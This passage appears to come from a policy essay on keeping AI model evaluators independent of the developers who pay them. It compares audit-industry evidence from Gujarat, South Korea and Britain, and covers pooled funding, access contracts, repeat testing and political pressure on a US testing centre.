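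The firms and the independent directors told CPIA that the change had improved the firms' culture and helped improve audits. They are not neutral judges of their own reform, and CPIA accepts that the reform's effect is hard to distinguish from that of stricter supervision and heavy investment in the same years. The firms also said that separation was expensive, and doubted that small firms could manage all of it.

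An evaluator with 35 staff would have the same trouble. If it had only one expert on monitoring AI agents, both teams would need that person.

Splitting into two companies would help only if the companies had different owners, since separate subsidiaries were not enough at the Indian rating agencies. A full split would also make it harder for evaluators to get help from the advisers, and preserving that help was one of the main arguments for Britain's milder version.

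A small evaluator can more simply choose not to sell advice to the developers it evaluates. It then doesn't need separate teams for those clients, and it can still advise everyone else. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires roughly the same of auditors. The evidence that consulting harms audits is weaker when the work is for companies the firm doesn't audit, though that work can still distract the firm.

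Whatever the structure, evaluation staff should not earn more when the organization sells more advice. This rule costs almost nothing, but the evidence for it is thin. Paying American audit partners for cross-selling may have made them more lenient, but the type of pay made no significant difference in the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents. The rule is also incomplete at a startup, because staff who own shares gain from advisory sales however their bonuses are calculated.

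### Somebody else chooses and pays

The Gujarat trial is the strongest evidence for any safeguard here, though it supports random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements only as a package. Auditors liked the higher, fixed fee, and Duflo and colleagues had more volunteers than they needed.

The evidence from South Korea is less encouraging. Since 2019, listed companies that have chosen their own auditor for six years have had to use one chosen by regulators for the next three. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) found that audit quality fell on average at these companies, but rose at those that had kept the same auditor for at least six years. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, used a different measure and found better financial reporting under the system. Korean regulators had earlier chosen auditors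 for selected companies, and Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found that audit quality did not improve in the years when regulators made the choice.

Many of the pollution auditors in Gujarat had not been doing the work at all, so there was a lot to improve. Korean auditors presumably were already doing the work, and a newly assigned auditor has to learn the company, which could cancel out the gain in independence. AI evaluators are probably closer to the Korean auditors in this respect. If they were assigned to a developer for several years at a time, they would have to learn a new company less often.

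The Korean reform also seems to have been expensive. According to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views*, the average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won in 2021, though the same law made other changes.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund for AI evaluation. Each leading developer would contribute, for instance, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the paper estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the evaluators. Six contributions at the bottom of that range would total $60 million a year, which would pay for a lot of evaluation. But a developer that rents computing power instead of building data centers would have little capital spending and so pay little, unless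 the formula also counted rent.

The money could come from several places, each with its own weakness:

- A voluntary pool could start soonest, but a developer could leave after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, provide the first money, which would give developers influence over the pool's design.
- A compulsory levy would prevent developers from leaving, but probably needs a law.
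- Insurers want to know the true risk before they set a price. However, they care only about losses that they would have to pay for, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy covers.
- A regulator could choose and pay evaluators directly, but politicians could put pressure on it.

Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers or regulators especially promising, but recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence. None of these arrangements works if the developer can still buy advice from the evaluator the pool assigns to it. The pool would have to ban such contracts during the evaluation and for some time afterwards.

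### Access that the developer can't withdraw

Changing who pays the evaluator doesn't help much if the developer can still deny it access. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. The top grade requires that someone other than the audited organization appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable access rights.

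A contract could come fairly close to this by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, say two years or the next three major models, and letting the developer end it early only for a serious breach such as a leak. An arbitrator would decide whether such a breach had occurred. For publication, the contract could copy METR's October terms with Anthropic, which allowed redactions but no veto over the conclusions. The evaluator would count any refusal of access without a good reason against the developer, which Brundage and colleagues say is established practice in auditing.

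No experiment has tested these terms, but they address the conflict of interest that affects even evaluators that take no money. However, a developer may admit fewer outsiders if it can't easily remove them. It could also obstruct the work without breaching the contract, for example by answering questions late or giving access only a few days before a release, so the contract should set deadlines for the developer as well as the evaluator.

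### Repeating some of the work

The Gujarat trial and the research on inspections of audit firms both support checking evaluators' work. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat, without the first knowing in advance which ones. For a judgment about a risk report, the second evaluator would read the same evidence and write its own conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's. This is a weaker check because two experts can disagree in good faith.

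The engineers who re-measured pollution came from colleges that would never audit those factories, so they weren't competing with the auditors for customers. AI has few such outsiders. Evaluators who review each other's work might be too lenient because they are friends, or too harsh because they are rivals. An inspecting body with its own staff would avoid some of this. Britain's regulator inspects a sample of audits, chosen partly by risk, and published its results alongside separate reports on six large firms (FRC, 2025). An inspector of AI evaluators could also sample evaluations and publish what it finds.

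Two evaluators may also overlook the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula for this. If each of two checkers misses a share p of the problems, and the correlation between their misses is r, then

share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5%, so the second checker is much less useful. Ghanem and Al-Bander focus mainly on AI auditors built on the same model as the system they audit. But two human teams that use the same AI model to grade their results could also have correlated misses, so the second team should use different tools where it can.

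Repeat testing requires the developer to keep the tested version of the model available and exposes confidential information to more people. If these drawbacks rule out repeating every evaluation, the second evaluator should start with the results that most affect whether a model is released.

### Political pressure on public evaluators

A government body could appoint evaluators, inspect them or do the testing itself. It doesn't need to please a paying client, but it may face political pressure from the government.

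The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department center that tests advanced models, shows the risk. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, citing a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House wanted CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. One director had left within days and the next within months, and the center had no permanent replacement. It had also stopped publishing its findings.

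Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to help the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Nothing in these reports shows that anyone altered a test result, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone did unless the center publishes its findings.

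A public evaluator would be harder to pressure if its director served a fixed term and could lose the job only for misconduct, and if a levy funded it instead of an annual budget. The law should also require it to publish its results by a deadline and note anything removed for security. It could still come under political pressure. Members of Congress proposed abolishing the board that inspects American audit firms, even though it has several of these protections. That is a reason to keep private evaluators as well, since an administration that can replace an agency's director has less power over a nonprofit with many donors. Public evaluators are still needed because a developer can't offer them contracts as easily as it can offer them to private ones.

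### An evaluator with $8 million from one developer

Suppose an evaluator earns $12 million a year. Developer A pays it $2 million for evaluation, half for testing models and half for reviewing A's risk report. A also pays it $6 million for advice and products, including help designing the monitoring system that the risk report relies on. The other $4 million comes from donors and from evaluating other developers.

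The ban on evaluating its own designs would stop the evaluator from reviewing the risk report. The evaluator would lose $1 million, but A would still supply $7 million of its remaining $11 million, or 64%. The ban therefore prevents self-review but hardly changes the evaluator's dependence on A. The table shows the effects of other rules or choices, assuming the evaluator can keep the rest of its work.

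| Rule or choice | Income from A | Total income | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $8 million | $12 million | 67% |
| Cap advice at 70% of evaluation fees | $3.4 million | $7.4 million | 46% |
| Sell A no advice | $2 million | $6 million | 33% |
| Stop evaluating A | $6 million | $10 million | 60% |
| Sell the $6 million of advice to developer B instead | $2 million | $12 million | 17% |
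| Sell A no advice, and let a pool pay for evaluating A | $0 | $6 million | 0% |

If the evaluator had to choose between advising A and evaluating A, it would probably keep the $6 million advising work and give up the $2 million evaluation work. That is acceptable if another evaluator can take over. If nobody else can run a particular test, such as a specialized one for biological weapons, the evaluator could keep running only that test, disclose the exception, and have a second team repeat as much of it as possible.

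Selling the advice to B would bring A's share close to 15%, but B would then supply half of the evaluator's income, and the evaluator could no longer evaluate B.

Even without advisory work, A would supply a third of the evaluator's income. To bring A's share below 15%, the evaluator would need more than $11.3 million from other sources, almost three times what it has. Payment from a pool solves this more directly, because A could then not reward the evaluator or stop paying it. Repeating a fifth of the model tests, which cost $1 million in total, would add about $0.2 million.

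### What to adopt first

Developers and evaluators could put the following terms into contracts now, without a new law or a larger market:

1. The evaluator doesn't evaluate anything that it helped to design, or a risk report that relies heavily on it, until the waiting period is over.
2. An evaluator that judges a developer's overall case for safety sells that developer nothing else. Evaluators that only run tests may sell it other services if the board committee approves them in advance.
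3. The evaluator publishes its income from each developer by type, including free computing, and explains any share above 15%.
4. Evaluation staff get no bonus or promotion for selling advice.
5. The developer guarantees access for a fixed period and can't veto the conclusions.
6. A second evaluator repeats a sample of the tests that matter most to the decision to release a model.

The second rule is the most likely to cost evaluators money. But few organizations make overall judgments today, so its stricter half would affect only a small part of the market.

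Once at least ten developers regularly buy evaluations, or the law requires them to, the rules could be stricter. No evaluator could sell advice to a developer it evaluates, and it would become realistic to strictly limit each evaluator to earning 15% of its income from any one developer. A levy would pay for evaluations, an independent body would assign evaluators for several years at a time, and inspectors would check their work and publish the results for each evaluator. Large firms that wanted to keep both businesses would have to separate them under the British model. The levy and independent assignment should come first, even before the market reaches that size, because they are the only measures here that stop a developer from choosing who evaluates it.
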